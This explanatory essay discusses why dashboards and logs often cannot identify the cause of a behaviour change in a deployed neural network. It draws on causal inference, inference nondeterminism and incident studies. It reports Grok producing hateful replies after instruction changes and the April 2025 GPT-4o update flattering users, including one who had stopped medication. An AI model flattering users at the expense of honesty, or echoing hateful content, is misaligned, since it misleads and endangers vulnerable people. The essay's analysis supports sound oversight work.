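# Why monitoring alone often cannot explain a change in a deployed neural network's behaviour

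## How the behaviour of a deployed network can change

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough for the job. A network counts as deployed once people or other software depend on its outputs. Banks use neural networks to score loan applications, and chatbots use very large ones, called large language models, to answer questions.

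A deployed network can start to behave differently from one week to the next. For example, a chatbot might refuse requests it used to answer, or a fraud detector might flag twice as many payments. Operators usually notice the change in their records, which include scores, logs and sometimes recordings of the network's internal activity. Explaining the change from the same records is much harder, mainly because so many things could have caused it, most of which don't change the weights.

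### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed model's weights stay the same until people change them, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains. Developers change them by training the model further (fine-tuning) or by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), and customers may not hear of it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) records that the name has referred to several successive models.

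Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers associate some directions in activation space with concepts, such as a medical emergency, and call these directions features. Activations are determined by the weights, the input and the arithmetic, so a change in activations is normally caused by a change in one of these. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on harmful medical advice. Its activations stayed close to the original model's in the early stages of the computation and diverged in the last three.

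Other software prepares a request before it reaches the network. For a language model, this input pipeline splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and wraps them in a template that marks who is speaking. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, ran Meta's small Llama 3.2 model once directly and once through LangChain, a software wrapper. Both runs used the same weights and underlying engine, with all randomness switched off. The scores still differed by 0.049 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, because of how the wrapper handled the prompt.

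Operators also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of what each user writes. On 14 May 2025 somebody made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts that for a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", including to an account that had asked about a baseball player's statistics.

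A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A separate piece of code then draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a common setting that limits the draw to the most likely tokens, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Another setting, the temperature, controls how random the draw is, and at zero the code always takes the most likely token. Masoudian and colleagues ran the same three models through two tools of the Hugging Face library and compared the results on eleven metrics. None of the 33 comparisons showed a significant difference at temperature zero, but 19 did when each tool used its default settings.

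This arithmetic runs on different kinds of chips, and Anthropic alone serves Claude on three families of them. Chips round numbers, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch, the group of requests that the hardware processes together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that other people's prompts can therefore alter the arithmetic for a prompt whose own text is unchanged. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen because two candidates are sometimes almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, and the two answers continued from different words. The team ran a reasoning model with seven billion weights at temperature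 zero on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers have a large effect on accuracy; on the larger MATH500 set the standard deviation was about 1 point.

The serving software, or engine, can matter more than the chips. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the engine and kept the weights, prompts, sampling settings and hardware fixed. The same seven-billion-weight model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference library and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. The gap more likely comes from what Ollama does with the model after loading it than from the converted file format it needs. Masoudian and colleagues warn that the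 conversion can introduce small numerical differences, but llama.cpp, an engine that reads the same format, scored 78.2%. Pape and colleagues also trace part of the differences between engines to default settings that each one applies to the token probabilities. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, within a single engine, replacing only the routine for attention, one step of the computation, changed the output on 39% to 55% of prompts.

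A deployed model's behaviour can change because of the software around it, such as the code that routes requests to servers, search tools, filters and the app itself. In July 2025 an update to code upstream of Grok restored discarded instructions, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes xAI's conclusion that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Bugs, including one that misrouted requests, also caused a spell of poor answers from Claude that summer.

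A network's recorded behaviour can also change when nobody has modified the system, because its users have changed. Statisticians call it a distribution shift when some inputs become more or less frequent, or when the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Its model is not a neural network, but the point concerns the data. If subscribers listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them are about to cancel. If a database operation fails and fills in zeros for people who listen as much as ever, recorded activity falls in the same way, but nobody's plans have changed. The activity figures alone are not enough to tell whether the population has changed or the input pipeline has a fault.

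The measuring instrument can change too. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake lowered these estimates by up to 20% for recent models, though the models themselves had not changed.

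### When a difference counts as a behaviour change

Ciaperoni and colleagues give a definition that covers all these cases. Take a system before and after some update and call the two M₀ and M₁. Choose a metric B, a rule that assigns a number to each of them, and a threshold ε, which depends on the metric and on what is at stake. The behaviour has changed if

|B(M₁) − B(M₀)| > ε.

In their invented example, B is the share of urgent medical cases in which a chatbot tells the user to seek help at once. The original model does so 85% of the time, a fine-tuned one 90%, and the fine-tuned one with an added instruction to reason step by step only 20%. With ε at 10 percentage points, the fall of 70 points counts as a behaviour change but the rise of 5 does not. The added instruction caused the fall without any change to the weights, so a version has to mean the whole configuration of weights, instructions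 and serving software. If only the users or their data changed, the same formula compares two periods instead of two versions.

A measured change can exceed the threshold for importance and still be due to chance. On 100 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference between two independent samples of that size has a standard error of about 7 points, and a gap of 10 points could easily be luck. The result of a single test is even less reliable. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one of them on the next. The researchers read this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change, which it may have been, but ordinary random sampling could produce the same pair of results.

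The choice of B decides what anyone can notice, since a change that leaves B where it was does not exist as far as the record is concerned. Averages hide a good deal. If a new version gets 5% of the questions newly wrong and another 5% newly right, its accuracy stands still although one answer in ten has changed from right to wrong or back. *RADE* (2026) proposes a metric that catches such swaps: the probability that two versions treat the same request differently,

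D = Pr[g₀(x) ≠ g₁(x)],

where g₀(x) and g₁(x) are the kinds of outcome that the earlier and the changed version choose for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. This metric has its own blind spot, which *RADE* acknowledges: if both versions answer and the second answer is false, D does not move. Scores for correctness, for their part, can miss changes of form. In *Test Before You Deploy* some Claude models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, or wrapped their output in extra data, and a program that expects bare code can break on either.

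A badly chosen test can also make a small change in behaviour look like a large loss of ability. In 2023 researchers asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime, and reported a steep loss of accuracy. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and scored very well, while the June version almost always guessed "composite" and scored very badly. Neither could tell primes from composites, and on a test with equal numbers of each, both would have scored about 50%. The model's behaviour had changed, but the change was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

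### Four questions about a change

People who ask why a model has changed often fail to separate four questions that need different evidence: whether its behaviour changed, when and for whom it changed, which part of the system caused the change, and why that part had this effect.

xAI's account of the July 2025 incident happens to answer all four. Staff observed unacceptable replies on the morning of 8 July. The change had begun at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before and affected the Grok bot on X. The part responsible was the upstream code that had restored the old instructions. As for why, Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the company says that it ran experiments to find the operative lines. One of them told the bot to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the response, and in a hateful thread this made the replies hateful as well. Most investigations get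 less far.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that monitoring can reveal a lot about whether and when a deployed system changed, but almost nothing about which part changed. The researchers sent hourly queries to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which software can reach a model, for more than four months. They tracked the probabilities that the models gave to a single token and counted a change only if their statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They still found 37 changes, 34 of them on models whose weights are public. They had no list of real updates to check against, so they wrote to some providers to ask what had happened. Tests of this kind generally have the same problem. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames detection as a test of whether a model's weights are still the same, but also lists compilers, chips and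 routing errors among the things that affect outputs. A positive result is therefore better evidence that something changed than that the weights changed.

All nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version a general name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one that the published safety tests describe.

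Insiders can often find the part that broke but still not know how much it affected the network's predictions, because the size of a fault is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Leest and colleagues note that a failed database operation may wipe out a whole group of inputs and do little harm, while a short delay in updating one other input may badly degrade the predictions.

### What operators can observe

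Operators mostly rely on observational monitoring, in which they record the running system's inputs, outputs, internal activity or outcomes without altering the system to test a cause. Dashboards plot metrics such as accuracy, refusals or complaints over time. Correlations in data and logs show which inputs, users, servers or software releases the change coincides with. Activation displays show which internal numbers or features differ, for example between inputs the network now handles wrongly and those it does not. An intervention, by contrast, sets one part of the system to a chosen value and holds the rest fixed, as Pape and colleagues did when they swapped the engine but kept the model unchanged.

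## What separates a cause from a correlation

Suppose a company runs an assistant that succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. Easy requests make up 80% of the traffic, so the dashboard shows an overall success rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. The company then installs an update that raises the two rates to 96% and 62%. In the following week, the traffic shifts to half easy and half hard requests, and the overall rate falls to 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 62% = 79%. From the dashboard alone, most people would blame the update for the drop, although the change in traffic caused it.

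When engineers replay the old mix of requests through the new version, they get 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 62 = 89.2%. So the update helped by 1.2 points on the old traffic, even though the fall followed it. On the new traffic the old version would have scored 77.5%, which makes the update worth 1.5 points there, because it helps hard requests more and there are now more of them. The change in the mix therefore cost either 10.2 points or 10.5, depending on which of the two changes one makes first. (Shapley attribution, a method for dividing a total among several contributors, averages over such orders.)

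The replay holds the mix of requests fixed, which can hide part of the update's effect. If a new school term brought the hard requests, the update had nothing to do with them. But if users gave the new version harder work because they heard it was better, the update did lower the dashboard figure by changing what users asked, even though it made the assistant better at both kinds of request. To find out, the company would have to let users react to the update, for example by giving it to a random half of them and comparing the halves.

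### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate these levels with a language model that refuses some requests. Here, y = 1 if the model refuses a prompt, y = 0 if it complies, and h stands for some of its activations.

The activations h and refusal y are associated if p(y | h) ≠ p(y) in the records. An observer can then predict refusals from the activations. This does not show that the activations cause the refusals, because a confounder, something earlier in the network, may influence both.

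Pearl writes do(h := h̃) for an intervention that sets h to a chosen value h̃ while the rest of the computation runs as usual, and p(y | do(h := h̃)) for the resulting probability of refusal. This can differ a lot from the probability in the records. Suppose a feature is active on every prompt that mentions a weapon and on no others. These prompts are a tenth of the traffic, and the model refuses 90% of them and 2% of the rest, or 10.8% overall. Engineers then switch the feature on for every prompt, and the model still refuses 10.8%. The feature predicted refusal well, but switching it on did not raise the refusal rate. If refusals had risen, the engineers could have concluded that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they had found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals.

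A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, after a particular prompt x₀ has jailbroken the model, engineers may want to know which change to the activations would have made it refuse. Formally, they want the values h̃ for which setting h to h̃ on input x₀ gives y = 1, meaning a refusal. The average refusal rate doesn't answer this question. If an intervention turns 50 refusals into compliant answers and 50 compliant answers into refusals, the rate stays the same even though the outcome changed for all 100 prompts.

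Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models, and judged that readers could take roughly half the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed. They graded the claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use out of habit, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

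### Interventions and contrasts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes a related family of philosophical theories in which causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects". In James Woodward's influential 2003 version, X causes Y, roughly, if some possible intervention on X would change Y. For Woodward, an intervention must set the value of X in place of X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to anything else that influences Y.

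These conditions help check whether an update was tested fairly. If the company ships new weights together with a new serving engine, the engine can also affect the answers, so the release does not test the weights alone. If the company offers the update to volunteers, they may have unusually hard requests, in which case who gets the update is correlated with another cause of failure.

Critics object that the definition is circular, because intervening on X means causing X to change. This is a fair objection to any attempt to define causation without referring to causes. Woodward (2015) defends his account as a contribution to methodology, not a theory of what causation ultimately is. That seems to be enough for an engineer, who can know that copying a file replaced the system prompt without knowing whether the prompt affects refusals.

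People who investigate a behaviour change also want to know why the system behaves this way *rather than* the way it did before. Ciaperoni and colleagues return to their invented medical chatbot, which stopped telling people with urgent symptoms to seek help. An analysis of the changed version might show that words such as "mild" and "wait" weigh heavily when it advises against urgent care. But those words may have weighed just as heavily in the earlier version, in which case they do not explain the difference. Only a comparison of the two versions could show, say, that "chest pain" now carries less weight than it used to.

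A factor that stayed the same generally cannot explain a change on its own, however much it contributes to the behaviour. For example, hateful threads on X helped make Grok's replies hateful in July 2025. But if the threads were no worse than in June, the replies changed because the instruction to match the tone of a post was restored.

The answer also depends on the comparison. The company's dashboard showed 79% rather than last week's 88% because the mix of requests changed, while the update explains why it showed 79% rather than the 77.5% that the old version would have scored on the same traffic. People in a meeting can argue about the cause for a long time if they have different comparisons in mind.

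### Does the record leave the cause open?

There is a general argument that monitoring leaves the cause of a change open. It runs as follows.

1. Different mechanisms can produce the same joint record, meaning the same frequency for every combination of the recorded quantities.
2. When they do, the record alone cannot choose between them.
3. So anyone who names the cause must rely on an added assumption or on an intervention.

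If the company's traffic had stayed at 80% easy requests and the update had lowered the success rates to 87% on those and 47% on the rest, the dashboard would have shown 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 47 = 79%. It showed the same figure when the update was an improvement.

An operator who also logs the difficulty of each request can tell these two explanations apart. But if the longer log shows success on hard requests rising from 60% to 62%, the cause may be the update, or users may have learned to phrase hard requests more clearly. Both explanations predict the same frequencies for version, difficulty and outcome. The operator could record phrasing too, but one could then think of another explanation. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart an equivalence class. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh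 the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

The premise is true as a claim about what is possible, but we cannot use it to work out how many serious rival explanations remain in a given case. Each extra quantity that an operator records can rule some out. If a metric started to fall on Monday and the update went live on Tuesday, the update did not start the fall. I think people who apply the argument to any dashboard tend to overlook this.

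The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two mechanisms M₁ and M₂ after seeing a record R:

P(M₁ | R) / P(M₂ | R) = [P(R | M₁) / P(R | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)].

If the record is equally probable under both mechanisms, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. More data of the same kind won't help, because another month of dashboard readings would only estimate the 79% more precisely, and both mechanisms predict 79%. An investigator may still have good reason to favour one mechanism, for instance because updates caused nine of the last ten falls. But she is then assuming that this fall resembles the earlier ones, which the current record does not establish.

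The conclusion follows, but it does not rule out establishing a cause from observation combined with assumptions. Interventions need assumptions too. Replaying the old mix shows the effect of the update only if the engineers changed nothing else, such as the chips or the sampling settings. With either method, it is therefore useful to ask how well supported the assumptions are.

### When records are enough

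Sometimes the assumption is very well supported. For example, a company might route each request at random to one of two groups of servers, only one of which has received a new compiler so far, for capacity reasons. Random routing gives both groups the same mix of users and request difficulty, apart from chance, so if one group fails much more often, the cause is something that differs between the servers. This is a natural experiment. Nobody set it up as a test, but Woodward's conditions do not require an intervention to be deliberate. Ordinary logs are enough to show the result, but the operator has to check that the routing really was random and that the compiler was the only difference between the groups.

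Knowledge of how a system works can do the same job. A causal model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, predicts the effects of interventions and also settles the truth, or at least the probability, of counterfactual claims. Operators know a good part of such a model already, because people wrote the code that connects the pieces. Take the company's assistant again and write v for the version, d for the difficulty of a request and y for success. The dashboard reports

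p(y | v) = Σ_d p(y | v, d) p(d | v),

where the sum runs over easy and hard requests, weighted by how common each was while that version was in use. To find the effect of setting the version, one keeps the same weights p(d) whichever version is running:

p(y | do(v)) = Σ_d p(y | v, d) p(d).

With the old mix as the weights, this gives 89.2% from the logs alone. The calculation is correct if difficulty is the only feature of the requests that both changed along with the version and affects success. The result can be wrong if, for example, the hard requests in the second week were also longer than those in the first. Replaying the stored requests avoids this problem but requires a way to score answers that no user saw.

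Knowing a system's structure can even support a near-certain conclusion about a single event. If complete logs show that two runs used the same weights and input tokens and chose each next token without randomness, but the outputs still differ, then the arithmetic must have differed, because it is the only remaining source of variation.

The other reply to the argument is that a network's owner can intervene far more easily than most scientists. An engineer can run a stored prompt through two versions of the network, using the same random numbers to choose the tokens, and then repeat the test with a different change, whereas a doctor who gives a patient a drug cannot also see how the same patient would have done without it. The engineer can therefore answer some counterfactual questions about one prompt in one stored run by computing the answer, once she has decided what to hold fixed. Joshi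 and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is reasonable for claims about a mechanism in general.

Replays have limits too. A user's second message responds to the model's first answer, so if the replay changes that answer, the stored message may no longer make sense. Customers who can access a model only over the internet also usually can't restore its earlier weights, so the argument that monitoring alone often can't explain a change still largely applies to them. For the model's owner, the argument is mainly a reason to run the experiment.

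### Several causes at once

Experiments are harder to interpret when more than one thing has changed. Suppose a company ships two changes in the same week, a new instruction (A) and a new prompt template (B). The table gives invented error rates for four ways they might act.

| How the changes act | Neither installed | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A matters, B does nothing | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
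| Either is enough | 2% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| They act only together | 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| B masks A | 2% | 30% | 2% | 2% |

The company has records only for the weeks when neither change was in place and the weeks when both were. Unless B masks A, these records show a rise from 2% to 30% but not which pattern produced it.

When either change is enough to raise the error rate to 30%, undoing only A or only B leaves it there. An engineer who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the errors. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, write it as e = c ∨ a, which means that e occurs if c or a does, so setting c to false changes nothing while a is true. Cases like this are one reason why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, decades of discussion have cast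 doubt on every simple definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a more complicated definition, which allows one to ask whether c makes a difference when a is switched off. Engineers can test this by installing A on the earlier version without B.

If the changes act only together, undoing either one removes the whole 28-point rise. Adding the two effects would then give 56 points, twice the actual rise. Any division of the rise between the two changes is a convention. The company can still repair the fault by undoing whichever change it needs less.

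Masking is the worst of these cases for monitoring, because the dashboard shows nothing to investigate. The error rate stays at 2% while B masks A's fault. When somebody removes B months later, the rate jumps to 30% and the removal looks like the cause. It is the cause in the sense that it explains why the rate is 30% this week rather than 2%, but the fault to repair is in A. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround and exposed a compiler fault that it had been masking.

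Testing every combination of two changes takes four configurations, but testing every combination of ten takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A shorter plan is to add each change alone to the earlier version and remove each alone from the changed version, which takes 20 runs. If at most two of the ten changes matter, these runs reveal every pattern in the table. They would miss a fault that either A and B together or C and D together are enough to cause, because adding any one change doesn't produce the fault and removing any one doesn't cure it.

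### Experiments that leave several explanations

An intervention can also succeed and still leave the cause unclear. Suppose engineers roll back a release and the errors stop. The release contained a dozen changes, so they still don't know which one was responsible. The rollback also restarted the servers, which may have cleared a fault unrelated to the release. To test this, the engineers could use a placebo control, restarting the servers with the new release still in place to see whether the errors stop anyway. Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for controls of this kind in any explanation of a behaviour change, to separate the effect of a particular update from the drift that comes with any further training.

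Experiments inside the network have the same weakness. Activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, can show that a component is able to shift the output. But Joshi and colleagues point out that other components may shift it just as well, and that the behaviour might survive without the one tested. In steering experiments, the direction that researchers add may also mix several concepts, in which case the experiment does not show which of them changed the output.

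People can accept the same results and still disagree about the cause because they divide the system into different parts. One engineer may treat a release as a single variable and find that it caused the errors, while another lists its twelve changes separately and finds that eleven of them had no effect. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can count as a cause in one causal model but not in a closely related one. They consider this an advantage because people can then debate which model better represents the situation. The more detailed list is usually better for making a repair.

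### Causing a harm and explaining a change

The European Union's AI Act contains a causal test that is easy to confuse with an explanation of a behaviour change. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to health, to national authorities. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must do so no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

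The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the victim would not have suffered the harm "in its concrete form" had the system worked properly. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes the wrong decision. Redundant causes are a problem for this test, because if two malfunctions were each enough to produce the harm, it would still have occurred with only one of them. The words "in its concrete form" may help in some cases, since the harm might have come later or been less severe with only one malfunction, but not in all.

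The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list the chapter containing Article 73 among the exceptions. However, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Article 73's reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before then. The Commission had not yet published its final guidance when the Forum wrote.

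A system can meet this causal test without having changed. If a scanner has missed one tumour in ten since the day a hospital installed it, and a patient dies because a doctor relied on it, the scanner is causally linked to the death, but there is no change in its behaviour to explain. A chatbot can also change a great deal without harming anyone. Even when a change and a harm occur together, showing that a wrong output led to the harm does not show whether the weights, the prompt template or the input data made the output wrong. Ciaperoni and colleagues read the new regulations as requiring providers to document the causal chain behind a serious incident. Article 73 does require an investigation after the report, with a risk assessment and corrective action, but a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to trigger the report.

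Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, these alterations include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. An immediate rollback, often an engineer's first experiment, could therefore fall under the rule. Testing the rollback on a copy, while leaving the original system and its logs unchanged, should avoid the problem.

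## What performance dashboards detect and what they miss

Operators usually first see a behaviour change on a dashboard. Typical charts show how long the system takes to reply (latency), how many requests end in an error, how the model scores on a fixed set of test questions, and how often users click thumbs up or thumbs down. Other charts compare two versions in an A/B test, in which the operator gives each version to a randomly chosen group of users over the same days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the metrics the company checks in such tests.

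Latency and error rates are easy to measure precisely, but a chatbot can return a false answer quickly and without an error code. Test scores measure answer quality only on the test questions. User ratings cover real requests, but only a minority of users submit them.

### Alarms and dates

The simplest alarm goes off when a metric crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers normally fail and software scores 900 answers a day. The measured daily failure rate then has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 900) = 1 percentage point. An alarm set at 13% will go off by chance about once every two years. But if the underlying failure rate rises to 11% and stays there, the alarm will take more than a month, on average, to go off.

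Change-point detection does better because it looks for a lasting shift in the level of a series. One common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 10.5),

where x_t is the failure rate on day t in per cent. While the rate is normal, an average day takes half a point off the sum, which keeps returning to zero. Once the rate is 11%, the sum grows by about half a point a day. An alarm at S = 5 goes off after about ten days, and gives no more false alarms than the fixed line did.

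The last day the sum was zero is an estimate of when the change began. For such a small rise, the estimate can easily be off by several days, whereas a jump from 10% to 30% would be obvious the next morning. The chart also shows the size of the rise to within about half a point, if we compare the averages for the thirty days before and after that date.

### Which users the change affects

Operators can also split a chart into segments, for example by product, app version, language or server. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks about problems that varied with when they used it and which features they used. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes these problems to three unrelated product changes, each of which affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. The API,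 through which other companies' software calls the models, was not affected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

A split like this narrows the search a lot. If Claude Code and the API use the same weights and servers, a fault in the weights or servers should normally have shown up in both products. The exception would be a fault that only long programming sessions trigger, since those are more common in Claude Code.

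Without the right split, a fault that touches few requests almost vanishes into the average. Assume that an assistant succeeds on 90% of requests and that a fault lowers this to 70% on the requests it touches. If it touches 0.8% of them, the overall rate falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. If it touches 16%, the fall is 3.2 points. (These are the shares of one model's requests that a routing fault at Anthropic hit in August 2025, at first and in its worst hour.)

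How many requests does it take to notice? Suppose the operator compares two equal groups, one with the fault and one without. She wants a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of catching a real change (the power). Each group then needs about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

requests, where p is the normal success rate and d the fall, both as fractions. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.0016, n is about 550,000. With d = 0.032, it is about 1,400. (The formula assumes that both groups are equally variable. Correcting for this raises the second figure to about 1,600 and hardly changes the first.) Because n depends on the square of d, a fault that is 20 times as common needs only a four-hundredth as many requests.

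The operator has to know whether the answer to each of these requests was good. If one user in a hundred rates an answer, collecting 550,000 ratings takes 55 million requests. If the success rate also varies by half a point from week to week because people ask different things, comparing this week with last week can't isolate a fall of 0.16 points, however many requests it includes. In August 2025, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only late that month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

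An operator who happens to chart the affected requests separately can detect the change much more easily. On that chart, the success rate drops from 90% to 70%, and detecting a drop of that size takes about 60 requests per group. The affected requests make up 0.8% of the traffic, so it takes roughly 7,400 requests to collect 60 of them.

She will rarely know in advance which split to make, and if she makes a hundred, about five will give a false alarm at the 5% level. Using a stricter level of 0.05% for each chart reduces false alarms and raises the requirement only to about 140 affected requests per group, or 17,500 in all, still far below 550,000. It is harder to ensure that one of the hundred charts isolates the affected requests. If the fault occurs only in long conversations on one type of server, and nobody charts that combination, its effect stays diluted by unaffected requests.

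### Matching the date to a release

Once engineers know when a change began, they check what the company released around then. This is a good way to find possible causes, but the timing is only weak evidence for any one of them. Suppose a company makes ten releases a week, at random times, and the chart narrows the start of a change to a two-day window. The window will contain about three releases on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−20/7), or 94%. So the engineers will nearly always find a release that fits the date, even if something else caused the change.

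Narrowing the year's 520 releases to three saves a lot of work if the cause is one of the three and took effect immediately. A new feature may do no harm until people start using it, weeks after its release. The cause may also be another company's update, or a change in what users send, which no release log records.

Staggering a release gives much stronger evidence about what caused a change than releasing on a single date. Suppose a release reaches three groups of users on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and each group's failure rate rises on the day it gets the release. Any other cause would have had to follow the same timetable. A company that releases to everyone at once loses this evidence. Overlapping changes also weaken it, because the overall chart may then show an uneven decline with no single date to match to a change.

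### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these measurements in April 2025 and still released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The company builds such updates by testing many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combining them in one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

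OpenAI says that the new version generally looked fine in offline tests, which it runs before users see a model, and that the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test before launch seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the version, which staff called HH, stood out among several candidates in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

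Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Either way, the company had no sycophancy test among its deployment checks, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

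The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples, including a reply that congratulated a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

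The A/B test was a proper experiment with random groups. As designed, it probably detected a real increase in how much people liked the answers and how often they returned, but flattery has the same effects. OpenAI also used thumbs-up clicks both as a reward in training and as a measure in its A/B tests, so the test partly measured whether training had increased the behaviour it rewarded. A larger test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

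The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the extra flattery, but OpenAI had released an edited system prompt hours earlier, which could account for some of the improvement. OpenAI's account gives no measurements of sycophancy from before and after either step. The system prompt may also have contributed to the original problem, since Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

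The restored version was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version that OpenAI had just brought back, which it kept for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback is therefore evidence about why ChatGPT was worse in late April than in early April, but it can't explain why the March version was already sycophantic.

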